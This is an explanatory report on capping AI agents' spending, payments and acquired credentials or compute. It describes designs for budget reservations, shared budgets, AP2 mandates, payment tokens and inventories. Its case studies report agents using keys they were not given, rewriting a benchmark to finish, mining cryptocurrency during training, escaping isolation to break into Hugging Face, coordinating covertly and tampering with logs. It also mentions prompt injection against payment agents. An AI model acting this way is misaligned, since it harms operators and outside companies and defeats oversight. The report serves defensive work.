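Suppose a task makes three calls that cost $1 each, with reservations of $1.50, $2 and $3. Before the third call, the agent has spent $2 and has to reserve $3, so the task needs a budget of $5 even though it costs $3. An operator who sets the cap at the 99th percentile of past bills would therefore stop more than 1 task in 100. It is better to calculate the required budget, $Y$, for each past run and set the cap at the 99th percentile of those budgets.

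### Hidden tokens and wrong charges

A call to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can cost more than the amount reserved for it. Providers charge for the reasoning as output, although much of it never appears in the reply. Khan puts the hidden tokens at 5 to 50 times the visible ones and assumes the usual limit on reply length doesn't cap them. At $15 per million tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents, but 50,000 hidden tokens would add 75 cents.

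Khan's guarantee therefore excludes these models, which include many of the most capable ones. Where the provider offers a limit on reasoning, the remedy is to set it and include that amount in every reservation. This is safe, but when Khan tried it, reservations came to between 12 and 40 times the true cost.

Settlement relies on the usage that the provider reports, which can be wrong. Khan cites four problems of this kind from Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents. If the agent cancels a reply partway through, the reply can also end before the provider sends its final usage count. The software then returns too much money to the budget and lets the agent spend it again.

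Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each of several levels of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions went over the cap. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced the number to 593 and the average overrun to 23%. Few operators could correct it that often, though, because the true bill may arrive hours later.

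An operator who doesn't trust the provider's reports can keep the full reservation as the charge. The cap then holds even if the reports are wrong, as long as the reservations are large enough. But if reservations are 4 to 6 times the true cost, the agent will stop after spending only about a fifth of its budget.

### Budgets that sub-agents share

Sub-agents that share one budget can overspend it even when each one checks the balance first. Khan tested this with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one call, which cost 23 units. All three checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, so they all went ahead and spent a total of 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials.

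The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time use the shared balance. That sub-agent checks the balance and reserves what it needs before releasing the lock, so the next one sees a smaller balance. Without a lock, the sub-agents overspend whenever the calls they make at the same moment together cost more than the remaining budget. With a lock, 0 of 30 trials went over budget. These trials also had almost no randomness, so they demonstrate how the fault works but don't measure how often it would happen elsewhere.

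The lock also blocked some useful work. Each sub-agent reserved 31 units for a call that used 23, so only one could start, although two calls would have used 46 units and fitted easily within the cap. A tighter estimate would have let the second sub-agent run.

Operators can instead divide the budget in advance. With 60 units, each of the three sub-agents got 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could do anything. With 100 units, each got 33 and all three finished. Khan wrote this version in Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent a program from using certain values twice. A programmer who accidentally lets two sub-agents spend the same budget gets an error before the program runs. A correct lock keeps spending within the cap just as well, but Rust protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

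A shared budget lets busy sub-agents spend what others don't use, but one of them can take most of it. When Khan had four sub-agents share a five-cent budget, they spent four cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another made only 2.

A hierarchy of budgets can limit this. In Zhang's system, every charge counts against the agent that incurred it, the agent that started that one, and so on up the chain. An operator could give a task $10 and allow each of its five sub-agents up to $4. If a sub-agent spends $0.30, its own allowance and the task's both fall by $0.30. The task can't spend more than $10, even though the five allowances add up to $20.

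Zhang's counters measure model calls, tokens, data and processor time, so they don't give a total in dollars. What they count as one model call can also include several attempts to reach the provider, and the provider might charge for each attempt. An operator who wants to cap spending would have to apply prices to the counts and allow for these extra attempts.

### Retries and frozen grants

The accounting agent and the DN42 agent both overspent by retrying after an error. Khan's catalogue includes many smaller cases like these. It lists 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from 21 frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents. Another 47 entries cover related problems, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Of the 110 entries, 27 are mainly about retry loops, more than any other cause. This count is rough, because a second person who sorted the entries by cause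 agreed only moderately with the first.

Khan selected the frameworks from popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. A project qualified if it offered a limit on cost or tokens, or if a report's title mentioned excessive spending. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". This is a good way to find overspending but can't show how common it is. In a separate sample of 20 projects, chosen for popularity without using cost keywords, 12 had relevant reports, though only one person sorted the reports.

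The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150. Khan notes that developers often fixed a fault within days, but never before a user had paid for it. A catalogue of overruns is unlikely to include any that someone prevented, so this doesn't show how often prevention works.

A cap on each attempt doesn't limit total use across retries, because each retry gets a new budget. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each subtask a single grant of tokens. Their control software defines the subtasks before the run starts, and the agent can't add or change any. When a subtask is ready, the software grants it an amount based on earlier normal runs, or on the tokens its first request needs if that is higher, plus a margin. Restarting, replanning or renaming a subtask doesn't produce a second grant.

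The operator could have given the DN42 agent a single grant that covered only one set of servers. The first failed deployment would have used most of the grant, and the software would have refused the second. This would have prevented the duplicates, but an operator who sized the grant from the agent's own plan would still have paid for five large servers.

Chen and colleagues also set aside a fixed part of the total for recovering from interruptions, and nothing can refill it. At any time, the whole cap $H$ divides into five amounts:

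$$H = S + P + A_{\text{subtasks}} + A_{\text{free}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

$S$ is the number of tokens the agent has used, and $P$ is the number it has reserved for calls in progress. The other three amounts are unspent tokens: those granted to subtasks, those not yet granted, and those kept for recovery. Every step moves tokens from one category to another, so retries cannot increase the total.

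Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks, comparing an agent with budgets to one with the same task plan but no budgets. Without any attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks when using the model Qwen3.8-Flash, and they used almost the same number of tokens. In one attack, a tool returned up to 512 kilobytes of repetitive text. At 512 kilobytes, the agent without budgets used about 913,000 tokens per task, while the one with budgets used 77% fewer and completed slightly fewer tasks.

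Budgets did less well against the other attacks. When tools repeatedly added useless text that stayed in the agent's context, budgets saved 22.5% of tokens at the highest intensity, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. When tools returned false timeout errors, budgets saved only 5%. That attack most resembles what happened to the accounting agent, but it involved at most four errors per task, so there was little waste to prevent. The result doesn't show how the design would handle a loop of 15,000 calls.

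Without the recovery fund, the agent with budgets completed 21% to 31% of tasks under attack, compared with 55% to 64% with it. A single grant that is too small for a difficult subtask will end the whole task unless the agent has a reserve to draw on. The method also depends on dividing a task into known parts beforehand, which is easier for changing a flight than for indexing an unfamiliar network.

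### Limits that the provider enforces

The operator's ledger records only the requests that pass through the operator's software. It doesn't record requests from a thief using a stolen key on another computer, or from an agent that finds a second way to reach the service. The provider's systems have to enforce the limit on those requests.

Some providers refuse an agent's next request once it reaches its limit. Khan gives the example of ATXP, a payment service that rejects requests from an agent whose prepaid wallet is empty. Other providers check spending periodically. AWS Budgets, for instance, can withdraw access automatically when recorded spending passes a threshold, but the record may be many hours old. Khan considers provider-side limits stronger than any in the operator's software because the operator's code can't bypass them, but they may still take effect too late if the spending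 record is out of date.

| Control | When it acts | Likely overshoot | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation in the operator's software | Before each request | None, if the estimate is high enough | Requests sent some other way |
| Check after each call | When the call returns | One call for each agent running at once | Requests sent some other way |
| Provider's limit on reply length | During the reply | None for that reply's visible text | The number of replies |
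| Prepaid wallet | At the next request after the money runs out | Calls already in progress | Services that don't charge the wallet |
| Budget based on billing data | Hours to a day later | Everything spent in the meantime | Fast loops that end before the data arrives |

Most operators will need one control from the first two rows and one from the last two. The operator's software can set a separate limit for each task and add up charges from several providers, which a provider usually can't do. The provider's limit contains the damage if the software fails or someone steals a key. Where a service accepts a wallet, it is the better choice of the two because its delay is much shorter.

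Operators should also check what a provider means by a cap. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) describes Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney who believed he had a $250 spending cap with Google. After someone misused his account, he found charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. Google's systems had automatically moved him to a higher billing tier, and such moves raised customers' limits to as much as $100,000. Google later refunded him.

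An operator can measure $d$ by setting a $5 limit on a test account, trying to spend $10, and timing how long the provider takes to refuse a request. If $d$ is one minute, an agent that spends as fast as the accounting agent could go about $830 over the limit. If the whole $10 goes through and the provider refuses no requests that day, the operator should treat the limit as an alert and rely on reservations instead.

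## Capping what an agent may buy

An agent can spend its whole budget on one purchase, so a purchase limit has to take effect before the payment goes through. This now concerns consumers as well as companies, since OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can buy things through the accounts their users connect. They work with more than 4,000 apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), and on 2 December OpenAI began offering them to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

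Some Dots can also pay by card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that hides the card's details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes similar plans by Visa and OpenAI for spending caps and merchant restrictions.

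A user who approves purchases in advance doesn't see each one before it happens. They could tell the agent to spend no more than $50, but the agent might misread this limit, or text on a web page might lead the agent to ignore it. So someone other than the agent has to check each payment and be able to refuse it.

### One unattended purchase, step by step

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for payments by agents. Google later gave version 0.2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

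In AP2, a *mandate* is a record of what an agent may do, with a digital signature that exposes any later change. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet. A *closed* mandate covers one specific purchase. Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes for up to $200 and won't be around when the agent finds them. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

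1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with the user's key. The mandates also name the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them.
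3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains codes calculated from the checkout and the open mandate, so nobody can attach it to a different purchase.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the *credential provider*, the company that holds the user's card details. This company checks the signatures, compares the payment with the user's conditions, and issues a payment token.
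6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the cart against the user's conditions and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandates again. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user lets the agent pay one named shop up to $200 within an hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199. If the price had been $201, the agent could still have signed a closed mandate, but the credential provider would have had to refuse it.

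AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in *deterministic code* (ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input), even when the merchant or credential provider uses a language model to communicate with the agent. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes nobody can prevent *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. A malicious web page might convince the agent that $900 is a bargain, but a program enforcing a $200 limit would still reject the purchase.

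The arrangement is weaker if the agent's provider signs mandates with its own key instead of the user's. Merchants then have to trust the provider to get the user's consent first. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows this but requires the provider to keep the signing key away from the agent, which could otherwise set its own limits.

### Limits on one payment and on the total

An open payment mandate can include eight kinds of constraint, and four of them matter most for caps.

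| Constraint | What it allows | What the checker must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | A payment between a minimum and a maximum, in one currency | Nothing |
| Allowed payees | A payment to any merchant on a list | Nothing |
| Recurrence | Repeated payments, on demand or at a set frequency such as monthly, with an optional maximum number | When earlier payments happened, and how many there were |
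| Budget | Payments that together stay within a total | The sum of earlier payments |

Suppose a user signs a mandate that lets an agent buy office supplies whenever it needs them, with a limit of $50 per purchase but no limit on the total. The agent could make 40 purchases at $50 each and spend $2,000 without breaking the mandate. If the user allowed only one payment a month and at most 12 payments, the agent could spend no more than $600. If the user instead set a total budget of $200, the fifth $50 purchase would fail.

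In symbols, if $a_n$ is the amount of the $n$-th payment, a single-payment limit $M$ and a total budget $B$ require

$$a_n \leq M \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} a_i \leq B$$

A checker can test the first condition using only the mandate and the payment. The second also requires the amounts of all earlier payments, which are not in the open mandate because the user signed it before the agent bought anything. A checker with no record of those payments would compare each purchase with the full $200 budget and pass all 40, since each costs less than $200.

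Developers should also check the units. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Software that read a limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would allow payments of up to $20,000 instead of $200. A test payment one cent over the limit would reveal the mistake.

### Who remembers the earlier payments

The credential provider is the natural party to keep the running total, because AP2 requires it to check every constraint on the payment and AP2's *Implementation Considerations* makes it responsible for storing the payment receipts. But the credential provider need not be independent, since the company that runs the agent or a merchant can take on this role.

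A merchant that tracks an agent's total spending may know only about its own sales. *Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a contributor's proposal for AP2's GitHub project, gives the example of an agent with a $100 budget that tries to spend $60 at each of two merchants. Each merchant checks the budget, finds no earlier spending in its own records, and accepts, so the agent spends $120.

The proposed fix is a single ledger that both merchants must check before accepting payment. It reserves the money for each purchase, as the operator's software does for model calls. The first merchant's request leaves $40, so the second request, for $60, fails.

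A credential provider that handles all of the user's payments could keep this ledger itself. This would work less well for a mandate that allows payment methods from several providers. One of AP2's examples allows both a card and an account on UPI, an Indian system for instant bank payments. If a different company handled each method, and neither knew what the other had approved, an agent with a $100 budget could spend $100 through each company.

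Some checkers don't enforce a limit on total spending. FARIGATE, a service that verifies AP2 mandates, enforces amount ranges, payees and dates. It records budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them, and it discloses this in its reports. A company that relied on FARIGATE alone would have a limit on each purchase but none on the total. AP2's rule for constraint types that a checker doesn't recognize is safer, because it treats them as failed.

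### Rules that bind only the agent

The shoe mandate was meant for one pair, but a hijacked agent could sign closed mandates for two carts at once. Each payment would be $199, which is under the $200 limit. AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second closed mandate unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. But AP2 only allows the credential provider, card network and payment processor to reject the second payment, and doesn't require them to.

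AP2 also relies on the agent to narrow its own mandate after a successful purchase, often so far that it can't use the mandate again. This is a problem because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. Developers can largely fix it by keeping the agent's signing key in deterministic code that the language model can't change, as AP2 suggests. That code would refuse to sign a second purchase until it received a genuine receipt rejecting the first. A credential provider that always rejects reuse offers better protection, because it doesn't depend on the developer getting that code right.

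Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't specify how one agent can pass a mandate to another. An open mandate names one agent's key, so a sub-agent with a different key can't use it. AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate, so giving each sub-agent its own mandate would multiply the total they could spend. To prevent this, the user would need a shared limit outside AP2, such as on the card.

Mandates also restrict only the purchases that use them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a standard for transactions between agents and online shops, requires a merchant to refuse a checkout without a mandate once both sides have agreed to use AP2 for the session. At a shop that doesn't support AP2, an agent logged in to the user's account might be able to pay with a saved card and no mandate. To prevent this, the user would have to remove the saved card or set a limit with the bank.

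### Payment tokens and who sets their limits

The payments company Stripe instead uses a *shared payment token*, which lets a seller charge a customer's card without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. In the example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, the maximum is $10 and the token lasts for 24 hours. Stripe records how much the seller has charged and deactivates the token when the total reaches the maximum.

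This protects the customer well against a dishonest seller or a stolen token. It does much less to restrain the agent, because the agent sets the maximum, which Stripe describes as matching the transaction total. If the agent decides to buy $900 shoes, it issues a $900 token, and the payment is within the limit.

Stripe seems to use "agent" for the whole application that holds the Stripe account, including its ordinary code. If that code compares each purchase with a limit the user chose, and the language model can't change the limit or issue tokens directly, the token can carry a real cap. If the model chooses the amount, the token only limits what the seller can charge for a purchase the model has already chosen.

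Each token also has its own limit. An application that issues 40 tokens for $50 each has authorized $2,000, just like the office-supplies mandate with no total. The developer would need to add up the tokens' limits and refuse to issue another token when the total gets too high.

### Prefunded wallets

A simpler way to cap the total is to give the agent a wallet with little money in it. Fireblocks, which manages digital currency for companies, describes a system in which the agent never holds the key that authorizes payments and must ask Fireblocks to sign each one. The company that owns the wallet can set a maximum per payment, an hourly or daily limit, and a list of allowed recipients. Fireblocks enforces these rules, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

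The agent software can check that the wallet has enough money before paying, but this check doesn't limit the price. If the wallet has enough, the software will pay whatever the seller charges unless one of the company's rules forbids it. Fireblocks recommends keeping the balance small, partly because these transfers are irreversible.

A wallet's balance limits an agent's total spending only until someone adds more money. Suppose a company refills an agent's wallet to $100 every Monday and sets a daily limit of $30. A faulty agent could spend $30 a day from Monday to Wednesday and the last $10 on Thursday. If the refills were automatic and nobody noticed, it could spend $5,200 in 52 weeks. Someone should check what the agent bought before each refill.

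A limit per period can also let an agent spend twice the limit in a short time. If the $30 limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $30 at 11:59 p.m. and another $30 two minutes later. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period avoids this, but the wallet provider then has to store the time of each payment as well as the day's total.

The three methods differ mainly in who chooses the limit and how much spending it covers.

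| Method | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | What total it can cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The user, through a trusted surface | Credential provider, merchant and payment processor | All payments under one mandate, if the checker remembers them |
| Stripe token | The application that runs the agent | Stripe | Charges by one seller under one token |
| Prefunded wallet | The company that funds it | The wallet provider | All payments from the wallet, until someone refills it |

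### New payees and scheduled payments

Companies often give each supplier a separate budget. An agent that may pay each of three suppliers $500 a month can spend $1,500 a month in total. If someone adds seven more suppliers under the same rule, the total rises to $5,000, although the limit per supplier hasn't changed. An agent that can add payees itself can therefore raise the limit on its total spending.

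An agent-wide limit prevents this, much as a fleet-wide cap does when the number of tasks grows. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, documentation from a payments company, describes a system that enforces limits both for each payee and for the agent as a whole. It warns that software checking only the payee limits could schedule more spending than the agent's overall limit allows. Dakota also requires a second authorized person to sign any change to a mandate, so the agent shouldn't be able to loosen its limits alone.

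A scheduled payment has to count against the limit before it goes out, because the money is already committed. In Dakota's example, an agent has spent $4,500 in July and scheduled another $1,000, leaving $14,500, so the limit must be $20,000. If Dakota ignored the scheduled payment, the agent would appear to have $15,500 left. If the agent spent all of that, the system would refuse the $1,000 payment on its due date and the supplier would go unpaid.

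Dakota counts each scheduled payment against the month in which it is due. This tracks each month's spending accurately, but it doesn't limit the total an agent can schedule. Under a $20,000 monthly limit, an agent could schedule $20,000 for each of the next 12 months, or $240,000 in all, without exceeding the limit in any month. Dakota also offers a limit on spending over the mandate's lifetime, which would cap that total.

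Dakota reports the remaining balance but doesn't reserve it, so the final check can still refuse a payment that seemed to fit. If stored data is faulty and Dakota can't work out the balance, it treats the balance as zero and refuses payment. This may delay payment of a legitimate bill, but it is safer than assuming the agent has money left.

### Valid purchases that nobody wanted

An agent can stay within every limit and still make a payment the user didn't want. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer accepts the order because the user gave the agent's application permission to use their account with the retailer weeks earlier, and that permission is still valid.

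This is the weakness of a *standing authorization*, a permission that stays in force from one task to the next. The retailer knows the agent may use the account, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. A $50 spending limit wouldn't stop the purchase, because the shirt costs less. Each company's records of its part in the transaction can be accurate without showing whether the task allowed the purchase.

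AP2 solves part of this problem. Its checkout mandate can list the items the agent may buy, so an agent with a mandate for shoes can't use it to buy a shirt. A user who only wants a search doesn't have to sign a mandate. However, AP2 lets the agent choose which existing mandate fits a purchase. Suppose the user signed a mandate last month for a shirt costing up to $30, and it hasn't expired or been used. If the user asks the agent today only to search for shirts, the agent could use the old mandate to buy one, and the purchase would pass every check.

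Short expiry times make this less likely, and AP2 recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task. The mandate can expire quickly if the agent will buy within the hour, but if the user is waiting for a price to fall, it may need to last for months.

Some wishes are hard to turn into constraints. AP2's documentation gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the price, but whether the seats are close enough depends on the venue and what the user had in mind. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request may ask the user to come back and confirm.

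Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into specific limits, such as "no purchase", which the user approves before the agent starts. The provider would sign these limits and attach a reference number for the task. The retailer would check each order against the limits, even if the agent had broader access to the account. This would have stopped the shirt order, but only if the provider translated the request correctly and the retailer took part.

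AP2's signed records can help show what the user approved, but they don't determine who pays for a mistake. Some retailers have already decided this themselves. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar quotes terms from Target under which purchases by a customer's AI agent are "considered transactions authorized by you". A Target customer whose agent ignored an instruction not to buy would probably have to return the item like any other unwanted purchase.

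## Tracking the compute, credentials and permissions an agent gains

A payment leaves a record of its amount, but much of what an agent can gain leaves no record that clear. An agent might read a password in a file, receive an administrator's role, or use processing power on a machine that somebody already pays for. To cap these gains, an operator needs an *inventory* of everything the agent holds. Software separate from the agent should compile it, and the agent should not be able to change it.

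### Keeping the inventory

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, record every machine, key, role, account and sub-agent that it holds or could reach.
2. List what the task allows, with an end time for anything temporary.
3. Record the agent's holdings again at regular intervals, and once more when the task ends.
4. Explain every difference between the holdings and the list, and take back whatever the task doesn't allow.

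In symbols, if $H_t$ is the set of things the agent holds at time $t$, and $A_t$ is the set the task allows at that time, the operator has to account for

$$U_t = H_t \setminus A_t$$

which is everything in the first set that isn't in the second. Suppose an agent has two hours to repair a failing test in a company's booking software. Its inventory might look like this:

| | 9:00 (start) | Task allows | 10:00 | 11:00 (end) | Explanation |
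|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 3 during the task, 1 afterwards | 3 | 2 | The agent left a test machine running |
| Keys | 1, for the code | The same key | 1 | 2 | The agent created a key to the test database at 10:40 |
| Roles | Edit one repository | The same role | Edit one repository | Edit all repositories | A colleague widened the role at 10:20, at the agent's request |
| Accounts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The agent joined an outside testing service, then closed the account |
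| Sub-agents | 0 | Up to 4 | 4 | 0 | Within the allowance |

At 10:00, $U_t$ contains one account. At 11:00, it contains a machine, a key and the wider role. The operator should stop the machine, cancel the key and restore the old role. They should also find out what data the agent sent to the testing service, because closing an account doesn't retrieve it.

An operator who compared only the 9:00 and 11:00 records would never learn about the account. Even hourly checks would miss a key that the agent creates at 10:10 and deletes at 10:50, so the inventory should also include reports of each creation and deletion as it happens, from any system that provides them.

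The operator knows who widened the role and why, but that explanation doesn't make the wider access permissible, since repairing one test doesn't require access to every repository.

The comparison is also useful for finding what the agent had at the start but no longer has, since a missing backup or log file needs an explanation too.

### Why the list includes what the agent could reach

An agent can use a key in a file it can read as easily as one the operator gave it. If the task doesn't permit using that key, $U_t$ already contains the key at 9:00, and the operator can remove it before the agent does anything.

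dev112 (2026), in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes a case that this check would have caught. The developer had split a large image and video analysis job across ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, all running on a subscription. When one session reached the subscription's usage limit, it wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid API instead, with a key from a settings file in its working folder. The scripts sent 1,917 requests in one day and cost about $453. They also used a key to Google's Gemini models from the same file.

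The instructions didn't forbid the paid API because dev112 hadn't considered that the agent might use it. Listing what the session could reach doesn't require predicting what the agent will use. The list would have included both keys, neither of which the task needed.

The same case shows why an operator shouldn't build the inventory from the agent's own log. Codex's log contained no paid calls, because the scripts ran as separate programs and made the calls themselves. The developer found the traffic on the billing dashboard.

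An agent may also try to alter its records. OpenAI reviewed runs of the models behind a serious incident in July 2026 and found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. The attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### Compute

The simplest control on compute is a *quota*, a limit that the cloud provider enforces on how many machines or processors an account can have. A quota of eight processors would have blocked the first of the DN42 agent's 48-processor machines. Quotas usually apply to a whole account, so if several agents and a team of engineers share an account, its quota has to be high enough for all of them. To cap one agent with a quota, the operator has to give that agent its own account.

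Below the quota, the operator can count both machines and *processes*, the programs running on each machine. The scripts in dev112's case added no machines, but they would have appeared in a list of processes. A coding agent starts programs all the time, so the number of processes means little by itself. Knowing which processes contact outside services is more useful.

Neither count includes machines that belong to someone else. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents ran code in a container (an isolated workspace) rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had left the container open so that anyone on the internet could run code in it, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI's cloud account would have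 shown no extra machine, and Modal would have billed its customer. OpenAI's only sign would have been network traffic to an unexpected destination.

Network traffic was also the first sign in a case of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, reports that the mining happened while the developers were training the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

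Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times, so the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the agent's logs showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic.

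The agent had diverted graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone past the firewall. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or needed to complete them.

The developers had already rented the processors used for the mining, so no quota would have stopped it and a count of machines wouldn't have changed. The model's logs contained the evidence, but the developers found it only after firewall alerts led them to it.

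The case is weaker evidence about agents' goals. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour a side effect of training an agent to use tools, but doesn't explain why the agent mined cryptocurrency or report how much processing power it diverted. An agent accumulating money for later use could have triggered the same firewall alerts as one repeating something from its training data.

Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of processing power and little bandwidth, so an alert on traffic volume could easily miss it. A list of permitted destinations works better. If a training episode needs to contact only a package server and a grading program, any other connection should be recorded in the inventory as an unexplained difference.

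Operators can also check hardware that should be idle:

$$\text{unexplained hours} = \text{busy hours measured} - \text{hours of recorded jobs}$$

Suppose a company rents 100 graphics processors for a day. Its job records account for 1,500 processor-hours, but the processors were busy for 1,700, so the company needs to explain the other 200. This check might not have caught ROME, because the mining coincided with training episodes and the company could have recorded it as part of them. Comparing similar episodes would be more revealing. If most use two processor-hours and one uses six, the operator should check what else was running during that episode.

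### Credentials: issued, found and created

An inventory should record how the agent got each credential, because this affects what the operator has to do about it. If the operator issued the credential for the task, they can cancel it when the task ends. The agent may instead have found an existing credential in a settings file, on a public website or inside a system it broke into. A found credential may belong to another company, and cancelling it may disrupt other people's work. If the agent created a new key or account, the operator can delete it once they know it exists.

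Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, says it was charged $1,768 in one night after an agent used an API key it had found in a local settings file. The company's agents were running a benchmark, a standard test, on models covered by a subscription, so extra runs should have cost nothing. The key was billed per call, and one line in the agents' instructions prohibited its use. When an agent couldn't complete a run the intended way, it rewrote the benchmark's software to call the same models with that key.

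The five runs cost $4,167 on that key, 94% of the month's spending on it. The key had no cap or alert. Because 161 scripts shared it, tracing the charges to the benchmark took a lot of work.

Improvado removed the key from the settings file and reports that daily spending fell by 99.4%, from roughly $278 to under $2. The drop mainly shows that the benchmark had caused nearly all the spending. The agents may still have looked for other ways to finish, and there may have been other keys for them to find.

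Still, removing the key was a better fix than a firmer instruction. If the agents need a service, Improvado recommends a *broker*, a program that holds the key and makes calls for the agent. The agent never reads the key, so it can't copy the key or use it elsewhere. The broker also gives the operator a complete record of calls made with the key. If each task had its own key, the operator would know at once which task was spending.

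A search for the passwords and keys within an agent's reach can miss some in emails, chat messages and old documents, where a scanner may not recognize them. An agent with internet access can also find strangers' keys, and there are too many of those for any operator to list before a task starts. The security firm GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new passwords and keys in public code on GitHub in 2025, according to Improvado.

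### What OpenAI's agents obtained in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the tests from the internet. The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another were ones no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was a research model that the company used only internally.

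OpenAI's technical report lists what the agents acquired. The table sorts the main credentials by how the agents obtained them.

| | At OpenAI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | A shared credential for an internal server that supplies software packages | None |
| Found or taken | The secret that the package server used to sign administrators' passes; access to cloud services that manage secrets and identities | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset; a login to an outside storage account; Hugging Face's credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging |
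| Created | 22 administrator accounts, which OpenAI later removed; new administrators' passes | New pods, or groups of containers, on Hugging Face's clusters |

With these, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, they gained control of a cluster and created public load balancers, which direct incoming traffic and could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI adds in a running statement on the incident that its models had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services.

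The Decoder reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions that took place over roughly two and a half days. That is nearly 300 an hour, too many for anyone to review as they happen. A list of new credentials and roles would have been far shorter.

Separate inventories for each agent, however, would have missed credentials that agents shared or left behind. The agents used the package server as a message board, and the one that found the 14 users' credentials posted them there for others. An operator should therefore count a shared credential as held by every agent that can read it. A credential can also outlast the run that found it. On 19 July, agents built on a different model recovered signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator's pass for themselves.

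Deleting the 22 administrator accounts would have achieved little while an agent could still use the secret that signs new passes, because the agent could keep making passes. A role that can edit other roles poses the same problem. For most tasks, an operator should cap both at zero, as with the payment-system password.

The issued credential is harder to deal with because the agents needed it to fetch software. As early as May, they also used it to leave one another messages, without exploiting any flaw. A list of what the agents had stored on the server would have been more useful than an inventory of credentials, which would have shown nothing new. OpenAI eventually disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

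A record of credentials also helped establish what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI first contacted it only as a customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved to the outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same incident.

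### Alerts for wider permissions

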